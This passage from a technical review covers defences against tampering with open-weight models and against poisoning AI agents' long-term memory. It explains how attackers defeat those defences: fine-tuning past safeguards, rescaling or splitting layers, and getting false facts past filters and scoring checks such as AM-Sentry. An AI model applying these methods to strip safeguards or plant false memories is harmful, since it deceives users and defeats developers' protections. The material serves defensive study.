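TAR made the attack take three to seven times longer at the four higher learning rates, but it no longer withstood hundreds of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had already noticed that TAR was weaker against learning rates unlike those in its training, and an attacker can simply try several rates.

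Hossain and colleagues also got poor results with TAR. The version its developers released lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without TAR. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

The filtered model's 126 steps are not directly comparable with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is between the two rates in the table that have results for filtering. They also excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered model in the later test started at 41%, well above chance, so it needed to improve less. Even so, the later result makes it hard to treat 10,000 steps as a general measure of how long the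 effect of filtering lasts.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that some of a model's apparent resistance can come from the scale of its weights, which an attacker can change. Attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, multiplies two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Making the queries eight times larger and the keys eight times smaller leaves the model's output unchanged but changes how the weights respond to training. After the same short attack, a rescaled version of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the same model without rescaling. A different rescaling of the unfiltered model lowered its score after the attack by 17.3 points, although the model had lost no information.

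Filtering also did poorly in a test on medical text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters, then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens. This doesn't contradict the figure of 300 million tokens for biological threats, since predicting medical prose may depend partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can learn faster than the facts needed to answer expert questions.

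Glarou and Jaggi improved on filtering by also using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. The number of tokens needed rose about 20-fold, to 2.09 million, with little effect on the model's general performance. The advantage over filtering alone was a factor of 3 in the smallest model and grew with model size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model.

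### Raising the cost of an attack

Defences that slow an attacker can still be worth having, but they don't keep the attacker out. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can attack the model repeatedly without the developer noticing, and needs to succeed only once. They can then publish the changed model for anyone to download, so a defence that makes the attack 20 times more expensive does so only for the first attacker. The developer can't recall copies already in circulation.

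The costs are also low in absolute terms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack on the filtered models took longer, about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. It would cost about $136 at $4 per processor-hour, the price that *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) assumes for the slightly older H100. That study found that fully recovering the filtered abilities cost more in larger models, so the price may rise as models grow.

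Rosati and colleagues show a limit to defences that slow an attacker's training. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies some of the internal scaling factors of a few layers by a large number, such as 10,000, and adds further layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but ordinary fine-tuning overshoots and wrecks the model. An attacker who understands this can split each altered layer into several gentler ones. If M is the largest scaling factor, splitting each layer into k layers reduces it to M^(1/k). With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the factor falls to 10. The attacker has to train a model up to k times larger, so the extra computation grows only in proportion to k. Rosati and colleagues' proof covers defences that slow training in this way, and they conclude that future defences will need to work differently.

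Tamirisa and colleagues set a more modest goal from the start. They assume an attacker who will not spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since anyone who could do so might as well train an unprotected model. A perfect defence would therefore make tampering as expensive as training a new model. Known defences fall far short of that, and the only way to stop outsiders from tampering altogether is to keep the weights from them.

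Defences that slow the loss of safeguards are more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may unintentionally weaken the safeguards, but it won't search for a learning rate that defeats these defences. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase knowledge of biological threats in models trained on filtered data.

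## Protecting stored memory with signatures, logs and secure hardware

If an intruder changes a colleague's address in the office assistant's database, the new entry looks like any other. Protected storage, the first of the three meanings of closed memory, is supposed to prevent such an edit or at least expose it. Exposing it is more realistic. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop whoever holds a digital record from altering or destroying it, so their design focuses on detection.

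### From access control to a hash chain

The simplest protection is access control, which allows only the assistant's own account to write entries to the database. This keeps out strangers and most other programs on the machine. But somebody has to administer the database, and the administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, can change any entry.

Hashes can reveal changes to stored entries. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the store keeps a hash beside each entry, anyone can recompute it and see whether the entry still matches. However, an intruder who can edit the entry can usually edit its hash too.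 Separate hashes also don't reveal a missing entry, because the remaining entries still match theirs.

A hash chain links the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. In a toy version with four entries, each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0, and an intruder changes the third entry from 30 to 31.

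| Position | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 45 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 31 | 34 |
| 4 | 64 | 95 | 64 | 02 |

If the intruder edits only the entry, the stored hash of 33 no longer matches it. If the intruder also replaces the last two hashes with 34 and 02, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, 95, can detect the change. With this toy function, the intruder could also change the fourth entry to 57 to bring the final hash back to 95, but nobody knows how to find such a replacement with SHA-256.

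*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* uses a hash chain for an agent's memory. The system appends a record of every write and every decision to allow or deny an action. Each record requires one hash and no extra call to the model, so the chain adds very little overhead.

### Keys and signatures

An intruder can recompute an ordinary hash chain because the hash function is public. A keyed hash prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a keyed chain on logs of ten entries. The researchers changed a field in a middle entry, deleted an entry, swapped two entries, replaced a hash with random characters, and forged the first entry and adjusted the second entry's link to it. The check detected all 500 cases, 100 of each kind.

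Any correct keyed chain should detect these edits, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The five kinds of tampering tested did not include removing the newest entries, restoring an older copy of the log, or using a stolen key.

A keyed hash has another drawback when several parties share a memory. Anyone who can check it can also forge it, because both tasks need the same secret. With a digital signature, the writer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The user, the assistant and each tool can then have their own keys, so the store records which of them wrote an entry.

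Ouyang and Hou (2026) built a memory system of this kind in *Memlineage*. Each signature covers the entry's text, its writer, the time, and a hash of the source material. When the agent retrieves an entry, the system checks the signature and, if the check fails, drops the entry before the model sees it. The registry of public keys also needs protection, since someone who could overwrite a registration might attach a trusted writer's name to their own key. Ouyang and Hou's registry therefore refuses a second registration under an existing name.

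### Proving that one entry is present

A long hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that it contains an old entry, an auditor has to work through the entries between that one and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that an event is in a log of 80 million events. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needs 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs. With four entries, the calculation is:

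- left = H(H(entry 1) ‖ H(entry 2))
- right = H(H(entry 3) ‖ H(entry 4))
- root = H(left ‖ right)

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the store supplies the entry and two hashes, the hash of entry 4 and the hash called left. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with the hash of entry 4 to get the hash called right, combines that with left, and compares the result with the known root.

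Each further level of the tree doubles the number of entries and adds one hash to the proof. Since 1,024 is 2^10, a proof for one entry among 1,024 contains ten hashes. With SHA-256 that is 320 bytes, however long the entries are.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. For a log of 1,024 entries, the proof contains at most eleven hashes. An owner who has kept last month's root can therefore check that nobody has since rewritten last month's memories, without keeping a copy of them.

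Keeping everything conflicts with a user's wish to have something forgotten. In Ouyang and Hou's system, deletion adds a signed marker with the reason, and the log keeps the original entry's hash, so an intruder can't delete a memory without leaving evidence. In principle, deletion could remove the text and keep its hash, which would satisfy most users who want the assistant to forget a medical detail.

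### Missing entries, old copies and stolen keys

A store can pass all these checks even after an intruder has tampered with it. Suppose the office assistant's newest entry is a correction from the user, saying that the colleague's supposed new address was a fraud. If an intruder deletes that entry and its hash, the earlier entries still form a valid chain, as the first three rows of the toy example do without the fourth. Every remaining signature is also valid, and the assistant goes back to using the false address.

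A rollback, which restores an old copy of the whole store, works the same way. The old entries, their signatures and the old root are all genuine. A dishonest administrator could use last month's backup to bring back a supplier's old bank details or a permission the user has since withdrawn.

The standard defense is to anchor the store externally by giving its latest root to someone the intruder doesn't control, such as an independent auditor. An auditor who has the root for 1,024 entries will notice if the store later contains only 1,023. The evidence must be kept separately because, as *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains, anyone who can rewrite a memory can also rewrite the fields used to verify it if they are in the same copy.

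An anchor is useful only if somebody checks it. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry immediately passes the new root to auditors, who ask the store to prove that each version is consistent with earlier ones. A store operator who knows that nobody will audit a version can tamper with it undetected. The operator could also show different versions to different auditors, so the auditors must compare the roots they received. Laurie and colleagues leave this comparison outside their specification and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

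If the assistant's owner sends the root to an auditor every midnight, an intruder at 6 p.m. can still remove anything stored that day. Sending it after every entry closes this gap, but the assistant then depends on the auditor's service being available whenever it saves something.

A version counter lets the assistant itself detect an old copy. The counter is kept outside the store, in a security chip or a separate service, and can only go up. Each save raises it by one, and the assistant signs the new number together with the root. If the store returns version 41 when the counter is at 57, the assistant refuses to load it. A legitimate restoration after a disk failure looks the same, so the owner needs an authorised way to accept an old copy, and attackers can target that procedure. A crash between raising the counter and saving the entry can also cause a false alarm.

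Neither measure helps much once an intruder has a writer's private key. The intruder can add new entries with valid signatures, and the auditor will see a store that is growing normally. The owner can revoke the key after discovering the theft. Earlier anchors then show which entries existed before the theft, but everything signed with the stolen key afterwards is suspect.

### Secure hardware and remote attestation

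A security chip can make a private key harder to steal by signing data without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the assistant's computer might still send false entries to the chip for signing, but only while the access lasts.

Some processors go further and run a whole program in a protected area that the computer's administrator cannot read or alter. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there:

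1. The processor hashes the program as it loads.
2. The user's device sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs the program's hash and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The device compares the hash with a list of approved programs. If it matches, the device sends the data, or the key that decrypts the stored memory.

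A hosting company could therefore store the memory files without being able to read or edit them. The company could still give the protected program an old copy, so the program also needs a version counter. An approved program can also have flaws. Crosby and Wallach mention trusted hardware as an alternative to auditing, but add that its security depends on protecting it from an attacker with complete physical access.

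There is little evidence on how well this works for agents' memories. Ouyang and Hou treat hardware protection for keys as an optional extension and leave it out of their main tests. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, 45 of them directly about agent security. It found that the integrity of persistent memory was one of the field's weak spots, and described signing and attestation as mature techniques that agent researchers had barely taken up. Its search ended in March 2026.

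Apple's Private Cloud Compute, deployed in 2024, relies on attestation and handles AI requests too demanding for a user's own device. Apple promises that the servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards, and that even its own administrators can't see the data. It publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect and lists each version in a public append-only log. A user's device encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.

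Users still have to trust Apple's hardware and rely on researchers to find flaws in the published software. The service also doesn't protect long-term memory, because Apple designed it not to keep any. If a device sends a request containing a false memory, the servers will process it privately and may well return a wrong answer.

### Signed model files

Publishers can protect model weights with the same tools. A large model usually consists of many files, so the publisher hashes each one, signs the list of hashes and releases the signature with the model. A company that downloads the model recomputes the hashes before loading it. This reveals whether somebody changed a file on the way, provided the company got the publisher's public key from a reliable source.

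Rollback is a problem here too. An old version with a known flaw still has its genuine signature, so the company has to check the version as well. A check at loading time also misses later changes in the computer's memory, such as a bit flipped by Rowhammer.

A system that keeps training needs a new signature after each update, because every update changes the hashes of its weights. If some of the training data came from an attacker, the developer will sign the poisoned weights too. The signature then confirms only that the developer produced those weights.

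### MutMem and memory that has to change

Signing a finished entry is fairly simple, but many memory systems also keep adjusting scores that affect how readily they recall each entry. By raising one entry's score and lowering another's, an intruder might make an assistant prefer an old address to a corrected one without changing any text. *MutMem*, an August 2026 draft (Saidi, 2026), describes a way to sign the system's own adjustments so that an auditor can distinguish them from unauthorised edits.

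MutMem gives each memory a recall score, w, between 0.1 and 3.0. When a memory proves useful or misleading, the system records a rating r of +1 or −1 and calculates:

j = tanh(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_L)

w_new = w × e^(ηj)

L is the number of ratings so far. The function tanh keeps j between −1 and 1, and η, normally 0.2, sets the speed of change. A result outside the permitted range is set to the nearest limit. If a memory starts at 1.0, one good rating raises its score to about 1.16, and six in a row raise it to the maximum of 3.0. Ratings don't weaken with age, but later ratings can reverse their effect.

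A change then goes through these steps:

1. The system rounds the new score to the nearest thousandth and handles it as a whole number, so that different programs will compute the same hash.
2. A system account called the housekeeper signs a record of the company, the memory, the old and new scores, and the event that justified the change.
3. The database checks the signature, the permitted range, and whether the old score is still the current one.
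4. The database adds the record to the memory's hash chain and updates the score in a single operation, so one cannot happen without the other.

If an intruder edits only the score, it no longer matches the last record in the chain. Recomputing the hashes doesn't help, because the intruder lacks the housekeeper's private key. The signature also names the company and the memory, so no one can copy an approved change to a different entry.

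Saidi tried to break these rules in a separate test database. The system refused direct edits, approvals borrowed from another memory or company, changes based on an outdated score, and attempts to split a chain in two. Saidi then bypassed the restrictions and altered a record, a signature, a live score and the identity of a signing key. The checking program detected all four changes. After Saidi restored the original values, all nine chains passed again, both in the database and in an independent program.

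Changes took little time or storage, with a median of 4.9 milliseconds and about 966 bytes each over 20 changes. Saidi ran the tests on one machine and did not compare the system with an unsigned version, so the figures don't show how much of the time the cryptography takes. The tests also did not include restoring an older copy of the entire database. Saidi acknowledges that an attacker who replaces the database and every outside copy of the verification data can present a consistent forgery, and that an attacker with a stolen housekeeper key can authorise malicious changes until the owner revokes the key.

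MutMem verifies memories before recalling them, but someone has to run a separate check to verify the whole store. It also never deletes individual memories, so a user who wants one erased has to wipe the entire store, which would be hard to accept in a personal assistant.

### What MutMem did with false passages

Saidi also tested MutMem on 100 questions, with five false passages planted for each. MutMem stored all 500 passages with valid signed records, because its signatures verify where a passage came from but not whether it is true.

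The defence came from a separate detector, which labelled all 500 false passages as likely poison. When Saidi made the system ignore these labels, false passages appeared among the top five results for 94 of the 100 questions, and the model answered 40% correctly. When the system used the labels, no false passages appeared in the top five, and accuracy rose to 65%. Without an attack, accuracy was 71% when the system ignored the labels and 68% when it used them, a difference that could be due to chance.

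The detector would probably do worse against the attacks on office assistants. Saidi tuned it on the same 100 questions. It looks for several passages from one session that share an unusual opening, and it labelled the first passage in each group only after the others had arrived. An attacker who sends a single email, as in MemGhost, creates no such group. The signatures on the labels let an auditor see who labelled a passage and why, but they don't make the label correct.

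The scoring rule could also help an attacker. An email to a false address usually arrives without an error message. If an assistant counted each delivery as a success, six such emails could raise the false address's score from 1.0 to the maximum, and the housekeeper would properly sign every increase.

### Authentic entries that are false

Ouyang and Hou measured this weakness by testing signatures and a Merkle log without their system's other defences. They used an agent that followed a fixed script. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

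| How the false entry gets in | No defence | Signatures and Merkle log |
|---|---|---|
| A writer without a registered key plants it | 100% | 0% |
| The agent accepts it and signs it | 100% | 100% |
| The agent derives it from outside material and signs the result | 100% | 100% |

Because the tests used a script, these figures show which attacks the signatures can block in principle. They don't measure how often a real model would be fooled. Ouyang and Hou's full system, which also tracks what each entry was derived from, blocked all three.

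The email about the colleague's address belongs in the lower rows. Torres and colleagues assumed a tamper-proof store, and emails of this kind still got into memory. The protections described here would not have kept them out. The assistant reads the email, writes down the false address and signs the entry with its own key. The store then extends its Merkle tree, an auditor receives the new root, the counter goes up by one, and attestation confirms that the approved program did all this.

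The records may help after the fraud comes to light. If the entry includes a hash of its source, an investigator can match the hash to the attacker's email and find out when the assistant stored the address. But the checks give the user no reason to investigate. When the user asks the assistant to send that colleague a contract, the signature is valid and the root matches the auditor's copy, so the assistant sends the contract to the attacker.

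## Controlling what is written to memory and what it may trigger

In the office example, nothing checks the attacker's claim before the assistant saves it, or the stored address before the contract goes out. Restricted writing, the second meaning of closed memory, adds a check at one or both of these points. An email about a colleague's real move would look much the same as the attacker's, so the check can't simply test whether the claim is true. It has to use other evidence, such as the wording of the message, its sender, or what the assistant could do with the information.

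### Filters for incoming text

Filters check the wording of outside material before the agent processes it, and flag or remove anything that looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on attack texts from MPBench and on harmless text. The figures are percentages.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Attacks with explicit signals caught | Attacks that read as ordinary facts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
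|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3 | 51.7 | 18.3 | 0.3 |
| DataFilter | 23.0 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| CommandSans | 52.3 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| PromptArmor | 67.7 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 1.0 |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to inspect the text, did best. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit signals, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only about 42% of those that read as ordinary facts or work records. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as attacks.

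Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 outside messages, ten of which contain plausible false facts. At these rates, PromptArmor would catch about four of the ten and flag about ten harmless messages. CommandSans would catch about three and flag about 445 harmless ones, too many for most people to keep using it.

Adapting the filters to memory poisoning helped little. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose to 48%, but the adapted filter flagged 5% of harmless texts. The adapted PromptArmor caught fewer attacks than the original. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, since a false network policy can have exactly the same form as a real one.

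Torres and colleagues got a similar result with their GhostWriter emails. DataFilter detected none of them. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

Dash and colleagues argue for defences that act before each memory is stored, when a system can check whether the agent is authorised to store it.

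### Scoring a memory before saving it

Torres and colleagues built a defence of this kind, AM-Sentry, which screens each candidate memory before it is stored. It has three policies. The most lenient saves a memory if a language model classifies it as likely to be useful. Under the middle policy, the model gives each candidate four scores between 0 and 1.

| Score | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
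| Origin | Where the content came from | User 1.0, internal email 0.8, client 0.5, untrusted sender 0.2, unknown 0 |
| Trust | How reliable the information seems | High 1.0, medium 0.5, low 0 |
| Type | What kind of content it is | Instruction 1.0, workflow 0.7, preference 0.5, contact information 0.1, fact 0 |
| Utility | How much it would help with later tasks | Essential 1.0, moderate 0.5, none 0 |

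An ordinary program then combines the scores into a usefulness score U and a vulnerability score V:

U = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

V = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry saves the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

Suppose an untrusted sender emails the assistant, telling it to copy a certain address on all client proposals. The email has an origin score of 0.2. Because it contains a standing instruction, its type score is 1.0, so V = 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8. AM-Sentry rejects it, however useful it seems.

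The other email gives a false new address for a colleague. Contact information has a type value of 0.1, so V = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model rates the address 1.0 for how essential it is and 0 for trust, U = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Both scores pass, so the system stores the false address.

The formula always gives a plain statement of fact a score of zero, and it treats contact details as almost harmless, although an email assistant uses them to decide where to send confidential mail. With the values in the table, V reaches 0.6 only for instructions from untrusted senders or unknown sources and for workflows from unknown sources. If an untrusted sender presents an order as a new office workflow, V is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the order passes.

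AM-Sentry can therefore stop a false fact only through its usefulness score. When trust is zero, it saves a claim only if that score exceeds about 0.67, so a moderately useful claim is rejected but an essential one is saved. An attacker can benefit from making a false claim sound important.

The middle policy did poorly when Torres and colleagues tested it with the polite and factual versions of their emails, which were the hardest to detect. At least 70% of the malicious content still got into memory with the GPT and Gemini models, compared with about 98% across all models without a defence. The DeepSeek model did about as badly as it did under the lenient policy, and sometimes worse.

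Torres and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights by intuition. Giving contact information a type value of 1.0 would stop the false address but also stop the assistant from saving the details of any new contact who writes from an unfamiliar address.

### The strictest policy and a second check

AM-Sentry's strictest policy uses a checklist of seven items, with high scores for safe content. The most important item asks whether a memory could cause harm, for example by redirecting communications or leaking information. A score below 0.6 on this item means immediate rejection. Otherwise the program calculates:

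F = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (contradiction + instruction + verifiability + justification) / 4

AM-Sentry rejects the memory if F is below 0.4. Otherwise, another language model checks the scores and the source information for signs that a prompt injection misled the model that did the scoring.

This policy worked much better. It let in an average of 15% of the malicious content with the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the detailed format.

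AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. The screen drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted source and contain instructions or claims that nobody can verify. With the strictest policy and the screen together, the attack's average success rate fell below 12% on the three more capable models and to 20% on Llama. The policy accounted for most of the reduction on the capable models, since little malicious content got past it. The screen must have contributed more on Llama, though Llama also acted on false memories less often than the other models without a defence.

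Torres and colleagues measured how much the policies and the screen reduced the agents' usefulness over a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. They tested whether each agent could recall information and use it in tasks, including information that had changed during the week. With the A-Mem architecture, the strictest policy or the screen typically lowered the match between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the agents chose the right tool about as often as before. With ExpeL, performance dropped more as the policies became stricter, and Llama refused many legitimate memories even under the lenient policy.

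These losses are small, but an average can hide a serious error. A colleague's genuine change of address redirects communications just as the attacker's false one does, so the checklist may reject it too. One such mistake would barely change the week's average score. Sunil and colleagues found a related problem with trust scores for health records, where a badly chosen threshold could block every entry or miss subtle attacks.

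None of the attackers in these tests knew about the defence. One who did would try to make the false address look harmless to the scoring model. Suppose the model gives it 1.0 for harmlessness, sensitivity, instruction and justification, 0.5 for contradiction, and 0 for source and verifiability. F is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.55, well above the limit, even though the source has the lowest possible score. The defence depends heavily on the language model scoring the address as dangerous, and an attacker can practise against a copy of that model.

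### Untrusted text in the agent's own words

A policy that considers the source can fail when the agent rewrites what it has read. Suppose the assistant reads the attacker's email, summarises the day's messages, and later uses that summary to update a contact list. The assistant wrote the list and the list has its valid signature, so a later check of only the writer will accept the false address as the assistant's own information.

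Ouyang and Hou designed Memlineage to preserve the connection. The system signs each entry, adds it to a log, and records its parents, which are the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent gets a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry.

Every entry also has a risk label: 0 for trusted content, 1 for content derived from trusted sources, 2 for content derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for outside content. A new entry c takes the highest label among its influential parents:

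risk(c) = the largest risk(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The threshold τ determines how much influence a parent needs for its label to count. If no parent exceeds it, the system labels the new entry as trusted. A higher threshold is therefore less strict, because the system ignores more untrusted parents.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the context a weight of 1. The label then never fades at any threshold below 1, but a single outside email in the context marks everything the agent writes from that context as untrusted. A more selective method uses another language model to estimate each parent's influence. That model has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it into giving a low estimate. Ouyang and Hou pass the text as quoted data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove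 it.

### How a label fades over several steps

Ouyang and Hou tested what happens if the estimated influence falls each time the agent rewrites the information. In their steepest example, the weight at step K is:

w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The weights for the first five steps are 0.9, 0.63, 0.441, 0.309 and 0.216. The untrusted label reaches the final entry only if every weight along the chain exceeds the threshold, so it is enough to check the last weight, which is the smallest. The table shows whether the label reached the final entry at three of the tested thresholds.

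| Steps | Last weight | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.216 | Yes | No | No |

A developer who tested only a single step might choose a threshold of 0.50 and lose the label by the third step. For five steps, the threshold must be below 0.216, and the highest tested value that qualifies is 0.10. By the formula, 0.20 would also work, but it was not tested and leaves little room for error.

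Ouyang and Hou wrote this sequence of weights into the test rather than obtaining it from a real model. A real model's estimates would vary from one summary to the next, and one low estimate anywhere in the chain would lose the label. The value of 0.10 is therefore an illustration and not a setting to copy.

### Checking the action

Memlineage lets an agent store and read outside content, but intervenes when the agent tries to do something sensitive, such as sending mail or money. For each such action, the developer lists which sources may supply each detail. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may determine who receives a payment, but a note from a stranger may not.

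If the detail comes from a source without that authority, the system can refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again. It can also replace the detail with one from an authorised source. In the office example, it could replace the attacker's address with the one in a trusted contact list. If the colleague's address really had changed, the contract would go to the old one until someone updated the list.

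In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, the full system stopped all three attacks, while signatures and a log alone stopped only one. The full system gave every parent a weight of 1, so the tests confirm only that the rules work when the system records every source.

In one small test with real models, the agent summarised a vendor's document in one session and used the summary in another. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with Memlineage, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (11% to 47% and 0% to 16%). GPT-5.2 never carried out the action, even without a defence, so its results cannot show whether Memlineage helps.

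The following results come from six combinations of a banking task and an attack, tested on an agent deliberately set up to trust its tools' output.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Refuse the action | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Replace the untrusted detail | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

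Refusing the action protected the money but often left the bill unpaid. Removing the untrusted text and retrying helped, but the agent kept attempting the malicious payment, and the system blocked 31 calls across the six tests. Replacing the malicious payment details with the correct ones needed only four blocks and four replacements, but the correct details came from the benchmark's own answers. A bank's assistant would need an equally reliable source, such as invoices from an authenticated system, and many everyday tasks have no such source.

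The banking test also took place within single sessions, so it tested the check on actions but not whether labels survive in long-term memory.

### What coarser controls cost

A simpler defence could withhold all memories or forbid every sensitive action while the context contains any untrusted text. Ouyang and Hou imitated both approaches in their scripted tests. Withholding memory stopped all three attacks but also prevented all four ordinary tasks, such as sending an email that the user had asked the agent to remember.

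Forbidding sensitive actions stopped the attacks and allowed the four ordinary tasks, but it blocked every action the user wanted in 13 further tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted information. Checking each detail separately blocked the attacker's values in all 13 and still let nine of them finish. This difference matters more than the perfect score on the four ordinary tasks, because an office assistant that reads outside mail will have mixed information in its context most of the time.

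Memlineage's usual settings also have gaps. If the agent saves a summary without recording the email it came from, the summary has no recorded source, or "parent", and the system treats it as trusted. The system can also lose the untrusted label when the agent records the email. With a threshold of 0.3, an untrusted parent with a weight of 0.2 had no effect as long as trusted material seemed to have more influence, and the attack succeeded. The system blocked the attack when the weight was 0.5.

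Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests. With these settings, the system counted every parent with a positive weight and refused any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent. However, a user's own reminder to send an email also has no parent, so the second rule blocked one of the four ordinary tasks. The user would have to confirm the request again when the email was due.

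### Information-flow control

Computer scientists have long used a stricter form of this idea, called information-flow control. Each piece of data has a label, and anything a program computes from several pieces takes the most restrictive of their labels. A policy then determines which labels an action may use. Memlineage follows the same rule when every parent has a weight of 1. Lower weights relax the rule to avoid marking too much as untrusted, and this also lets a label fade.

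Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies information-flow control to AI agents. As Ouyang and Hou describe it, Fides labels data for both confidentiality and integrity, tracks the labels through the agent's planned sequence of tool calls, and blocks calls that break the policy. Its decisions don't depend on a language model recognising an attack. The confidentiality labels also address the risk that an agent will reveal private information from its memory, which Memlineage doesn't address.

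CaMeL, another 2025 design, separates the user's request from outside text. One language model turns the request into a program, and another, which can't use tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. That text can supply a value such as a date, but it can't add a step to the program. This would stop an instruction in an email from making the assistant forward a file to a stranger. It would not be enough to stop a false address when the user has asked the assistant to look up an address and send a contract there. For that, the system also has to record that the address came from an untrusted source.

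That is difficult when the source is an email from last month. According to Ouyang and Hou, Fides discards its labels when a run ends, so an entry saved in one session returns in the next without them. They suggest using Fides on top of Memlineage, which would supply the labels for Fides to enforce, but they have not tested the combination.

Even with perfect labels, information-flow control checks only where information came from. It would block a true statement from an untrusted sender but allow a false one from an attacker who had taken over a trusted employee's mail account.

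### Agreement between memories, and asking the user

A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence, retrieves several related memories, compares the reasoning they lead to, and treats an entry that leads to different reasoning as suspect. It also keeps a separate store of lessons from past mistakes. Comparing memories suits an agent that remembers how it carried out tasks. If nine records of patient queries show the agent looking up the patient named in the question and one shows it looking up somebody else, the one that differs is probably wrong.

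Torres and colleagues object that the method doesn't apply to stores of facts, which contain no comparable chains of reasoning. For example, if one entry gives a person's old address and another gives the new one, there is no majority. If many past records contain the old address, a vote favours it even after a genuine move. An attacker can also send several messages that support the same false claim.

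A system can instead ask the user before it saves a memory or acts on it. Asking before saving lets the user object early, but people may approve a routine-looking change without checking it. Asking just before the contract goes out can give the user more information: "This address came from an outside email on 3 March and differs from the one you used before. Send the contract there?" The user can then see the risk and phone the colleague.

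A confirmation question has to come from the program that controls the action and show the actual address. The delayed "yes" attack on Gemini worked because the user's reply to one question triggered something else. People are also likely to approve questions without reading them if they are asked often. Ouyang and Hou offer confirmation as an option, but they refused suspicious actions automatically in their scripted attack tests, so the tests don't show how many false addresses people would catch.

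### PipePoison against eight defences

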